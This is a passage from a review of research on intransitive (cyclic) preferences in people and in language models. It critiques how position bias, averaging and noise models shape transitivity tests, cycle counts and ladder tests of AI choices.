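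Another objection is that the display could push people towards the predicted cycle even if they feel no regret. An outcome tends to get more weight when it appears in two columns than when one column shows the same total probability. Economists call this event-splitting, and it resembles the effect of dividing Birnbaum's marbles into more colours. The P-bet's prize of £8 filled two columns in the choice between the two bets, but it needs only one in a comparison with the sure sum. If seeing the £8 twice makes the P-bet more attractive, people may choose it over the $-bet but not over the sure sum, as the cycle requires.

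Baillon and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid this problem by never splitting or combining columns. It also deals with a weakness of most earlier studies, which gave everyone the same gambles. Two regret-averse people with different utility functions may cycle over different gambles, so a standard set may miss most cycles.

They therefore measured each of 54 students separately. Through a series of choices, they found the amount x₁ for which a one-third chance of x₁, with €11 otherwise, was exactly as good as a one-third chance of €20, with €16 otherwise. They then put x₁ in place of the €20 to find x₂, and continued up to x₅. Each increase makes up for the same loss, €11 instead of €16, so under regret theory the amounts are equally spaced in utility. On average they were about €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90. With x₀ for the initial €20, one of the 14 triples was:

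| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₂ | x₂ | x₂ |
| B | x₀ | x₃ | x₃ |
| C | x₁ | x₁ | x₄ |

A beats B by two steps in one state and loses by one step in each of the others. The same holds for B against C and C against A, so a regret-averse student should choose in a cycle. Further measurements indicated that 35 of the 50 students who remained after exclusions were regret-averse.

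Yet only 6% to 20% of students chose cyclically, depending on the triple, and cycles in the predicted direction were no more common than cycles in the opposite direction. More regret-averse students did not show more of the predicted cycles. When the researchers simulated people who followed regret theory with various amounts of error, cycles always made up more than 25% of responses, and about half in the more realistic simulations.

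Errors could account for all the observed cycles. The students reversed 27% of their answers when these choices came up again. With that reversal rate, people with fixed rankings and equal error rates would have produced cycles about 13.5% of the time, compared with the students' average of about 10%. In a 2013 version of the study, Baillon and colleagues also fitted the true-and-error model. They estimated that the share of students with truly cyclic preferences in the predicted direction was zero in ten triples and at most 9% in the others. A model without any truly cyclic preferences fitted about as well.

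In that version, the general intransitive model correctly predicted 49.6% of the students' choices, no better than chance, while prospect theory, which is transitive, predicted 55.9%. This is strong evidence against regret theory as an account of these choices, because the experiment used the conditions most favorable to it. The result is less relevant to threshold rules, which would predict cycles among other gambles.

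### Choosing the gamble more likely to win

David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna looked for cycles using gambles designed to produce them in people who simply choose whichever option is more likely to pay more. One triple, with three equally likely prizes in pounds for each gamble, was X = (15, 15, 3), Y = (10, 10, 10) and Z = (27, 5, 5). If each gamble is drawn separately, X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9.

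In Butler and Pogrebna's 2018 study, 100 people answered the questions for 11 such triples twice. Butler and Pogrebna reported some of the cycles they had designed the triples to elicit, but more in the opposite direction, which regret aversion can produce. Birnbaum objected to their statistical methods, which could not properly separate cyclic preferences from noise, and reanalysed the data with the true-and-error model. He still found significant evidence of intransitivity in four of the 11 triples, and estimated that 11% of the true preference patterns were cycles of the designed kind and 18% were the reverse. Butler agreed that the gambles had produced systematic violations of transitivity and that the design deserved further study.

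A group result like this could mean that a few people always cycle or that many people sometimes do. To find out which, Birnbaum ran the 30-session experiment mentioned above, using the four triples with the most cycles. Students completed all 30 sessions within two hours, and each session included every question twice. Of the seven students with significantly intransitive preferences, three showed the designed cycle and four showed the reverse.

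The rule of picking the gamble more likely to win fitted only one student's choices throughout. Another student almost always chose in the designed cycle on two triples but ranked the gambles consistently on the other two, which the rule does not allow. For 21 sessions, a third mostly ranked the gambles in two of the triples from the narrowest range of prizes to the widest. This student then switched to the designed cycle on all four triples, with no exceptions in the last eight sessions. Random error seems unlikely to have produced that run.

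### How common cyclic preferences are

Most people's choices are compatible with a ranking most of the time. Even with gambles selected to produce cycles, the most common preference pattern was transitive for 20 of Birnbaum's 22 students, and cycles accounted for an estimated 14% of true patterns across the group. But a few people seem to have cyclic preferences over some options, and group averages can hide them.

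The rate of intransitivity varies so much with the options that no single percentage describes people in general. Tversky's gambles produced significant violations in one of 18 unselected students, and Butler and Pogrebna's produced them in seven of 22, although the two studies used different tests. The rate can also differ between studies that use the same numerical amounts. For the triple above, Birnbaum estimated that 51% of true patterns in Butler and Pogrebna's data were cycles opposite to the designed one. The estimate was 2% in the later experiment, which used different people and dollars instead of pounds.

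The choice of noise model matters just as much. For the student who switched to a cycle after 21 sessions, the overall choice proportions satisfied the triangle inequality in all four triples because they mixed the cyclic sessions with the earlier ones. A researcher who looked only at these proportions would have classified the student as transitive.

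## Transitivity tests on language models' choice probabilities

People's preferences drift, and people answer only a limited number of questions. Testing language models avoids both problems, but the models' choices depend strongly on the order in which a prompt lists the options, and how researchers handle that order can determine whether a model looks transitive.

### Testing Llama models with Tversky's gambles

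In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober tested ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on Tversky's gambles and similar ones. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies built on the method.

The researchers used five sets of five gambles and presented every pair in both orders, giving 20 questions per set. They wrote each question in six formats, with the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign or with the word "dollars". They asked every version with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 answers. They restricted each answer to a single token because some base models, which have no training in following instructions, would otherwise choose one gamble, then the other, then neither.

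The researchers pooled the two orders, which gave 20 answers per pair. They used Bayes factors to compare each transitive model of choice with one that allows any choice probabilities. They counted a failure when the data favoured the unrestricted model by more than about three to one. Weak stochastic transitivity failed in one of 300 tests and the mixture-of-orders model in ten of 300. All 11 failures came from chat or instruct versions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs.

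These low counts are weaker evidence of transitivity than they seem, because an inconclusive Bayes factor does not count as a failure and pooling the two orders conceals position bias. A language model that always picks the first gamble would choose each gamble in a pair in 10 of the 20 answers. If all choice probabilities are equally plausible beforehand, the Bayes factor for these answers is about 19 in favour of the mixture model, close to the maximum of 20. For weak stochastic transitivity it is exactly 1, which is inconclusive. The language model would therefore pass both tests without comparing any gambles. The mixture model did best in most of the actual tests, most consistently for the base models. Choice proportions near one half would produce this result whether the language models had several rankings or none.

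Song and colleagues repeated the test in a 2026 paper, in press at *Computational Brain & Behavior*. They used 20 models, including the same ten Llama models, and read the choice probabilities from the first token. At a temperature of 1, weak stochastic transitivity failed in about 26% of the 600 combinations of model, gamble set and format, and the mixture model failed in about 11%. Much of this increase probably comes from the change of method. Exact probabilities have no sampling error to allow for, so a probability of 0.49 counts as a violation where the condition requires at least 0.5.

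The later results only partly support the earlier link between fine-tuning and intransitivity. Base models' choices still fitted the mixture model more often than those of instruction-tuned models (in 28.5 against 24.9 of 30 conditions on average), but they satisfied weak stochastic transitivity less often (19.9 against 24.4).

Most choices still fitted a ranking. Only 330 of 6,000 triples of gambles (5.5%) formed a cycle, compared with 25% for coin flips. About two thirds of the cycles ran in the direction Tversky had found. Song and colleagues report that violations are far more common in the models than among people choosing between the same gambles. The comparison is not quite fair, because tests on people allow for sampling error and so fail to detect small deviations.

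### How the order of the options creates cycles and rankings

A model that always picks the first option can produce a cycle, but if the prompts list the options differently, it can also seem to rank them or to be indifferent:

| Order of the options in each question | Choices | Apparent preferences |
|---|---|---|
| (X, Y), (Y, Z), (Z, X) | X, Y, Z | A perfect cycle |
| (X, Y), (Y, Z), (X, Z) | X, Y, X | A perfect ranking: X, Y, Z |
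| (Y, X), (Z, Y), (Z, X) | Y, Z, Z | The reverse ranking: Z, Y, X |
| Every pair in both orders, averaged | Each option half the time | Indifference |

Some models come close to this when the options are equally good. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered 12 models two identical investment portfolios, labelled A and B. Nine chose one label more than 95% of the time. Position also matters when the options differ. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed choices between texts by people and by language models, and found that order decided a median of 40% of the items, with a range of 8% to 84% across tests.

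The bias can also change direction. In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) had models choose between CVs and between paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. Researchers therefore can't measure the bias on one set of pairs and subtract it from the results on another.

Researchers can remove position bias from each pair separately by asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose a model's preference for x over y has log-odds of 2, and being listed first adds 4. When x comes first, its log-odds are 6, so the model picks it 99.8% of the time. When x comes second, its log-odds are −2, so the model picks it 12% of the time. Averaging 6 and −2 recovers the original preference of 2, which corresponds to a probability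 of 0.88. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.56, which still favours x but makes a fairly strong preference look almost like a tie. After Song and colleagues averaged the two orders in their data, almost no choice sets met strict thresholds of 75% or 90%, though many more had met them before.

Buchanan and Foster applied the log-odds correction to portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. They took triples in which a model's first two choices implied a ranking and checked whether the third choice agreed with it. It agreed in 86% of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in at least 95.7% for each of the other 11 models, while random choices would agree half the time. A model can therefore have a strong position bias and still rank options almost consistently. But these portfolios are easy to rank because each is described by only two numbers.

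Another approach is to discard every pair on which the answer changes with the order of the options. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this for models that judged summaries of articles, and found cycles in at most 1.7% of the remaining triples. But discarding these pairs also removes weak preferences. Yin and colleagues selected pairs of colours for which the models' choice at temperature zero depended on the order. When they sampled these pairs repeatedly at a temperature of 1, in both orders, three models showed a significant preference in eight of 12 cases.

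Cycles seem to be more common when the options are close in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, judge which of two answers better followed an instruction. Its judgements formed a cycle for 4.0% of instructions when the answers came from three models of clearly different quality, and for 8.5% when the three models were similar. They conclude that position bias contributes substantially to these cycles but does not explain all of them.

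### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture model and two forms of the single-ranking model on moral choices. Each option was a one-sentence description of a wrong that violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. One comparison paired a boy throwing rocks at cows with a former US general saying publicly that he would never buy an American product.

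The researchers arranged the descriptions in six blocks of decreasing severity, with one violation of each principle in every block. Five models each judged all 21 pairs in every block, in both orders. The researchers tested the two orders separately, which gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 in all. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed, and in how many of the six blocks the result was the same for both orders.

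| Model | Fits one ranking | Follows it at least 90% of the time on every pair | Fits a mixture | Same ranking or violations in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

With seven options, coin flips would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts, so 36 of 60 is far more than chance. But the ranking often depended on which option in a pair came first. Reversing each pair changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases. In the fourth block, Grok judged a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel to be the worst of the seven wrongs, but when the researchers reversed the pairs, it judged her conduct the second least bad.

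One would expect such near-complete reversals from a position-driven model if the questions happened to list the pairs in line with a ranking. But a model that always picked the first option would fit a ranking in both orders or in neither. In eight of the 30 cases, the choices fitted a ranking in only one order, so the content of the options must have mattered too.

Only GPT-5.2 gave the same full ranking in both orders, and only in two blocks. The two other stable results were cycles. In the second block, both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek judged a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech to be worse than a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, the boy's insult worse than the general's remark about American products, and the general's remark worse than the interruption. Because the cycle appears in both orders, a simple preference for the first or second option cannot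 have produced it. The preferences may still be very weak, since any probability above one half counts as a preference under weak stochastic transitivity.

The models may not have been ranking the moral principles themselves. People, not the models, classified the descriptions and rated their severity, and ratings within a block differed by up to about one point on a five-point scale. This matters for any claim that a model ranks physical care above loyalty, but not for the transitivity test, which depends only on whether a model's choices among seven fixed sentences fit a ranking.

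### What averaging does to the tests

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each language model's 12 choice probabilities for every pair of principles. After averaging, four of the five language models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model. All four ranked violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last, as most people do. Gemini's averaged probabilities fitted the mixture model, although none of its 12 separate choice sets had.

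This is because the choice probabilities that fit a mixture of rankings form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. If a model's choices fit a mixture with weight λ(r) on each ranking r under one prompt, and a mixture with weights μ(r) under another, then the averaged choices fit the mixture with weights (λ(r) + μ(r))/2. The same holds for averages over more than two prompts.

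If every set of choice probabilities fits a mixture of rankings, their average does too, but the average can also fit when none of the sets do. For example, a model that always picks the first option may choose in a perfect cycle when the researcher asks the questions one way, and in the reverse cycle when the researcher swaps the options in every pair. Neither cycle fits any mixture of rankings. Averaging them gives a probability of one half for every pair, which fits an equal mixture of any ranking and its reverse.

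Weak stochastic transitivity behaves differently, because choices that follow one ranking and choices that follow another can average out to a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give this example:

| | P(xy) | P(yz) | P(xz) | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice set | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | x, then y, then z |
| Second choice set | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | y, then z, then x |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | x over y, y over z, z over x |

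Llama 4 may be a real case of this. None of its 12 choice sets had more than five cyclic triples, but when its choices were averaged, 11 of 35 triples were cyclic, a higher rate than coin flips would produce.

Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings match none of the separate ones. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one their table gives for both orders of its fourth block. Averaging can therefore recover a ranking that a model follows in some contexts, although it exaggerates how widely the model follows it.

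Whether to average depends on the question. If someone uses a model as a judge and randomises the order of the options, the averaged probability describes how often each option will win. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over instructions, so its overall comparisons ranked the models consistently. But this is little evidence of whether its judgements on a single instruction are consistent. Averaging over Wasson and colleagues' six blocks also mixes different options, since "physical care" stands for a boy throwing rocks at cows in one block and a woman running over a squirrel in another.

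Pooling choices across several wordings and both option orders, as Chawla and colleagues do, can also make a model that follows a different fixed ranking under each wording look as if it draws a ranking at random. To tell the two apart, researchers have to analyse the wordings separately.

### Decisive choices that fail the mixture test

The mixture model's poor result of 13 in 60 is also partly due to how exact the test is. Eight choice sets followed one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. At least three of these did not fit any mixture of rankings, even though a mixture can consist almost entirely of one ranking.

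Small differences between error rates explain this. Suppose a model picks x over y and y over z with probability 0.999 each, and x over z with probability 0.99. It follows the ranking x, y, z almost perfectly, but it violates the triangle inequality because P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) is 1.008, above the limit of 1. The inequality means that the error rate on x and z can't exceed the sum of the other two error rates. Here it is 1%, while the other two add up to 0.2%.

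A model with a nearly fixed ranking need not satisfy this condition. If the three error rates were independent and equally likely to take any value up to some small limit, one triple in six would violate it. Seven options form 35 triples, so at least one violation would be very likely. A model whose probabilities are all near one half passes easily. The test therefore tends to favor indecisive models, and failing it is poor evidence against a stable ranking.

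Wasson and colleagues' test allows only for rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, because they reason that an identical prompt returns identical probabilities. In practice, an AI system may not be that stable. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which an AI system received the same 493 pairwise requests twice. The system chose the same winner 98.6% of the time, but its probabilities moved by 0.0119 on average, more than the 0.008 by which the example above fails. The system was not one of Wasson and colleagues' five models, whose probabilities may be steadier.

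Weak stochastic transitivity has an equally sharp cutoff at one half. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure how far each probability lies from the value a Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two. This measure distinguishes borderline cases from clear cycles, but it also penalises transitive agents whose choices do not fit the single scale that the model assumes.

### Answers before reasoning and without context

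First-token probabilities capture a model's answer before any reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether deliberation would make choices more transitive.

Reasoning before answering probably reduces position bias, at least where questions have correct answers. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking a model to reason step by step consistently reduced the bias, and that models with extended reasoning showed almost none. These tests used multiple-choice questions and questions about sets of documents. The effect may be smaller for choices between two moral wrongs, which often have no correct answer. If it does carry over, an agent that reasons before it acts would avoid many of the reversals in Wasson and colleagues' results, but cycles that do not depend on position might remain.

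The main tests also put each question in a fresh context, whereas an agent's context usually includes a record of its earlier actions. Song and colleagues gave 12 of their models a list of their ten most recent choices before each new question, and this made the models less consistent. The average number of conditions that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 of 30, and the number that fitted the mixture model fell from 26.4 to 16.7. A model can therefore pass a transitivity test on isolated questions but fail it when shown its earlier choices. Results also varied greatly with the order of the questions. For the base version of Llama 2 13B, the number of conditions that fitted the mixture model ranged from none to all 30 across ten random orders. These were mostly small models that answered without reasoning, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current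 agents.

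## Cycle counts and fitted utilities as models grow more capable

The transitivity tests described so far use five or seven options at a time. Other researchers give a model hundreds of varied options, count the cycles among its choices, and check whether a single utility function predicts those choices. They generally find fewer cycles in more capable models, but it is unclear how much of this trend reflects better-ordered preferences.

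### The standard test

The best-known study of this kind is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then tested 23 models as follows:

1. Show the model two outcomes and ask which it would prefer, with A or B as the only permitted answers. Repeat the question, usually ten times, swap the order of the outcomes, and average the answers.
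2. Draw triples of outcomes at random and estimate how often the model's preferences among the three form a cycle.
3. Fit a utility model to the choices.
4. Use the fitted utilities to predict choices left out of the fitting, and count how often they pick the right winner.

The utility model in step 3 is a Thurstone model that gives each outcome its own mean and variance. As in the earlier example with unequal noise, such a model can fit choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity, so a good fit is no evidence that a language model uses a single scale. The accuracy score in step 4 doesn't show whether the separate variances are needed, because the predicted winner is the outcome with the higher mean.

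The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. To avoid querying them all, the paper's method started with a random selection of pairs and then kept adding pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted means and few comparisons so far. This complicates the cycle count, which needs the choices for all three pairs in a triple. The paper doesn't explain what happens when one of the three is missing. If the fitted utilities supplied the missing choice, that step would itself make cycles less likely.

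### Fewer cycles and a better fit

The estimated chance of a cycle fell sharply as models scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and was below 1% for the largest models. The fitted utilities also became more accurate with scale. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

However, accuracy can be high even when an agent's choices contain many cycles. An agent that follows the priority heuristic has cyclic preferences in half of the triples of Tversky's five gambles, yet the ranking A, B, C, D, E agrees with seven of its ten pairwise choices. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be poor evidence that an agent's preferences form a ranking, even though it is well above the 50% expected from coin flips.

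The researchers also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's mean and variance from a model's internal activations as it read that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that the models represent something like the value of a single option, which an agent that only compares options in pairs would not need. But a probe that detects how desirable an outcome is in general would predict most choices even if the model used a different rule for close comparisons.

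For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, the fitted utilities barely changed when the researchers translated or reworded the questions, or placed them after long software-engineering logs. The utilities predicted free-form answers less well. In reply to open questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time.

### Models that must perform the chosen task

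Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle count with 20 mostly newer models that had to carry out the task they chose. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark score that ranged from 12 to 57 for these models. On the Quora-style questions, more capable models tended to have lower cycle rates, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Six alternatives to the index, including release date, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82 on these questions and between −0.41 and −0.63 on occupational tasks.

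Some of this trend could come from reduced noise. The study seems to have recorded one choice per pair, at a temperature of 1.0. If an agent with a fixed ranking cut its error rate from 10% to 1%, its cycle rate would fall from 9% to about 1%. More capable models may therefore have the same kind of ranking as weaker ones but depart from it less often. Consistent with this, more capable models also had stronger preferences, as measured by how far the fitted choice probabilities lay from one half.

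Position bias also affects the cycle count, because Wang and colleagues randomised the order of each pair and counted cycles in the raw choices. They therefore repeated the analysis without the models whose bias was at least 200 Elo points, enough to make a model pick one position 76% of the time when the options are equally attractive. On questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models (p = 0.02). The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant. On occupational tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25 (p = 0.42). This result is inconclusive because, with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.70 to +0.35.

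Wang and colleagues still consider the unfiltered results more representative. In their view, the choices are incoherent whether the cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent utilities. This is reasonable if the question is how dependable an agent's behaviour is, because anyone who controls the order of the options can steer a strongly biased agent.

But a cycle caused by position bias is little evidence of how the agent compares the options themselves. The agent may have a consistent ranking that the bias overrides, in which case correcting for the bias removes the cycle. A cycle predicted by regret theory or a threshold rule would remain after this correction. The unfiltered trend therefore supports the claim that more capable models choose more consistently, but gives weaker support to the claim that their preferences among tasks are more transitive. Asking every question with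 the options in both orders would have helped separate the two claims without excluding any models.

### One behaviour, three classifications

Mazeika and colleagues instead argue that a model showing position bias, answering "A" in both orders, is indifferent between the two options, and they average the orders so that it is scored that way. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. Averaging the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

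Both results could also occur if GPT-4o had a slight preference that position bias outweighed. Averaging would then improve the predictions simply by removing the bias. Yin and colleagues found such preferences in several models, in pairs where the order had decided the answer.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the four axioms of expected utility theory and counted any answer that changed with the order of the options as a violation of completeness. A model that always picks the first option therefore counts as indifferent in one study, often as intransitive in another, and as incomplete in this one, so the three studies' coherence scores are not directly comparable.

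### Why random triples are a weak test

A low cycle rate rules out an agent that chooses at random or has an unrelated preference for every pair, because such an agent would show cycles in about a quarter of all triples. A rate below 1% means a ranking describes most of a model's choices among varied outcomes.

The cycle counts are much weaker evidence against the theories that predict cycles. Regret theory in its usual form predicts no cycles among sure outcomes, and the options compared were sure outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook. The priority heuristic applies only to gambles. Mazeika and colleagues studied lotteries separately, comparing the fitted utility of each lottery with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The average gap shrank as models grew. This bears more directly on regret theory, but the average gap can be small even if a model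 departs from expected utility on the particular gambles where the theory predicts cycles.

Even among gambles, random triples would rarely expose an agent that always followed the priority heuristic. Suppose each gamble pays a prize or nothing, its chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and its prize is drawn independently. Three such gambles form a cycle only if both of these conditions hold:

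- When the gambles are lined up by their chance of winning, neighbours are less than 10 percentage points apart but the outer two are at least 10 points apart. This happens in 2.6% of triples.
- The prizes run in the opposite order to the chances of winning. This happens one time in six.

The agent would therefore show cycles in only 0.43% of random triples, a lower rate than the 1% bound for the largest models, although half of all triples of Tversky's gambles would form cycles. Changing the threshold does not help much:

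| Threshold on the chance of winning | Random triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 4.2% (the maximum) |

The triples in Wang and colleagues' study also tend to contain options that a model rates far apart. Each triple consists of questions from three different categories, and a model's favourite category is typically rated more than 600 Elo points above its least favourite, which corresponds to a 97% chance of being chosen over it. The model never has to choose between two questions from the same category, such as two requests for relationship advice, which might be harder.

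Random triples are therefore useful for checking whether a ranking summarizes an agent's choices well in general. To test a theory that predicts cycles, researchers need options that should produce cycles if the theory is right. Tversky's gambles, for example, should produce them if the agent follows a threshold rule.

### Testing with a slightly better option

One way to find closer comparisons is to improve an option slightly, as in the earlier example of the two jobs. An agent that prefers A to B should also prefer A+, a better version of A, to B. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle.

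Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test several language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three sizes of GPT-5.4. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set and had Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. They discarded ladders whose order was unclear and kept 100. In an example from a slide presentation of the same name by their research group, the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab (MINT), the middle step is a human feeling happy for ten minutes, the lowest is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is a happiness more intense than any the person has felt before.

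Each model chose between every step and each of 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order, at temperature zero. Each pairing of a ladder with an alternative therefore gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step, which should never fall as the steps improve. With 100 ladders, there are 3,000 curves per model.

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared each step with a fixed alternative, their probability of choosing the step rose or held steady all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for instance, became less likely to choose human happiness over saving one alligator when the happiness rose from the third step to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh.

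A falling curve contains a preference cycle only if the win rate drops from above one half to below it, although MINT describes falling curves in general as cycles. If the rate falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the model still prefers both steps to the alternative. The paper defines a measure of statistically significant reversals but reports neither its results nor a count of these crossings, so it is unknown how many of the 40% of curves contain cycles.

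A falling win rate is still informative because it can conflict with the mixture-of-orders model. Suppose an AI model always prefers the fifth step to the fourth. Any ranking that places the fourth step above the alternative must then also place the fifth above the alternative, so the fifth should win against the alternative at least as often as the fourth does. This is the triangle inequality with one probability set to 1. The ladder test is therefore closer to a test of the mixture-of-orders model than of weak stochastic transitivity. Like other exact tests of that model, it rejects a win-rate curve with any dip.

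GLM-4.5 Base, which had no post-training, had the worst result, passing on only 10.1% of curves. The strictness of the test probably explains part of this. The researchers scored the model from its token probabilities, which rarely tie, so even tiny dips count as failures. Preference for the ladder option still showed a significant upward trend in 87% of its curves. MINT takes the low score as strong support for the view that base models are mixtures of many personas, but that seems too much to infer from it.

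Other curves pass without testing the model much. If an alternative is far better or far worse than all seven steps, the win rate stays at 0 or 1 and never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, with 80.1% of its curves passing, but only 58.0% showed a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Random triples can also make a model look coherent when their options are far apart.

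A model can also fail without any cyclic preference if it doesn't rank a happy person against an alligator's life. When forced to choose, it might pick arbitrarily, and small differences in wording could then change its choice. Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest scores on religion and personal freedom, where missing rankings would be unsurprising, but only one ladder covers religion and only three cover personal freedom.

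The study also shows that choices can be predictable without following a consistent order. A logistic model based on the step number and the alternative predicted held-out choices with an average AUC of 0.918. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen win a higher probability than a randomly chosen loss.) Shuffling the step numbers reduced the AUC to 0.664, so the steps influenced the choices even where the order was inconsistent.

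### When the ranking depends on the baseline

Comparing every option with one fixed alternative can also change the ranking. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge model compares each tested model's answers with those of one baseline model. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking depends on which model is the baseline.

If the ranking changes with the choice of baseline by more than sampling error can explain, that is evidence against a single-scale model of the judge's choices. But this can happen without cycles. In the earlier Thurstone example with unequal noise, z would rank ahead of y when x is the baseline, even though y usually beats z.

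Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model faces every other, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Using many opponents reduces the influence of any one baseline. The method raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4% (Spearman) and from 82.1% to 86.3% (Kendall). This is evidence that the method produces a better overall ranking, but it does not show that the judge's individual choices are transitive or fit a single scale.

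### Reasoning and model size

Ajayi and colleagues dispute the link between capability and coherence. The table shows the percentage of curves that never fell for the six models they tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
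| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

Reasoning raised the scores of five of the six models, with large gains for all three versions of GPT-5.4. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini outscored the larger GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent. However, they compared sizes directly only within the GPT-5.4 family, so the evidence against a general trend is limited.

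Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning made models comply better with the axioms, including transitivity. Their evidence comes mainly from small models, such as the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which they ran with reasoning on and off. This is a cleaner comparison than one between different models. But some of their questions are easy to answer consistently. One triple compares telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and causing a death, and staying silent and causing a death. In their tests of continuity and independence, they told the models to maximise money, so those scores partly measure whether a model can work out which gamble is worth more. Prompting models to express an emotion, or altering their activations to induce one, reduced compliance slightly.

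Reasoning may also account for part of the trend in Wang and colleagues' data. Their six least capable models ran without reasoning, while the six most capable all used it on at least some questions. Models that reasoned also had less position bias. Their bias averaged 94 Elo points on questions and 101 on occupational tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for the other models. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of general capability from that of reasoning before answering by comparing these models.

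Reasoning cannot explain the earlier trend, though. The models that Mazeika and colleagues list are ordinary chat models, which they told to reply with only a letter, and cycles still became rarer with scale. Those models range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and the smallest may have struggled to understand some of the outcomes. Size could matter much more among the smallest models than among those that already understand the questions.

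Anthropic's system cards for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 also report preferences between tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, these preferences concern the tasks' harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. A preference for harder tasks, for example, would not show whether a model's choices among three particular tasks are transitive. The most capable models in the cycle counts and ladder tests are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All three have successors, so these studies cannot show whether the trend has continued in the models of late 2026.

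## Whether an intransitive model predicts AI choices better

Cycle counts show how often a ranking fails to describe an AI system's choices, but not whether a different model of choice would describe them better. No study appears to have shown that an intransitive choice model predicts AI choices better than a transitive one. Existing comparisons either leave out intransitive models or use options that cannot reveal a cycle.

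### What a fair comparison needs

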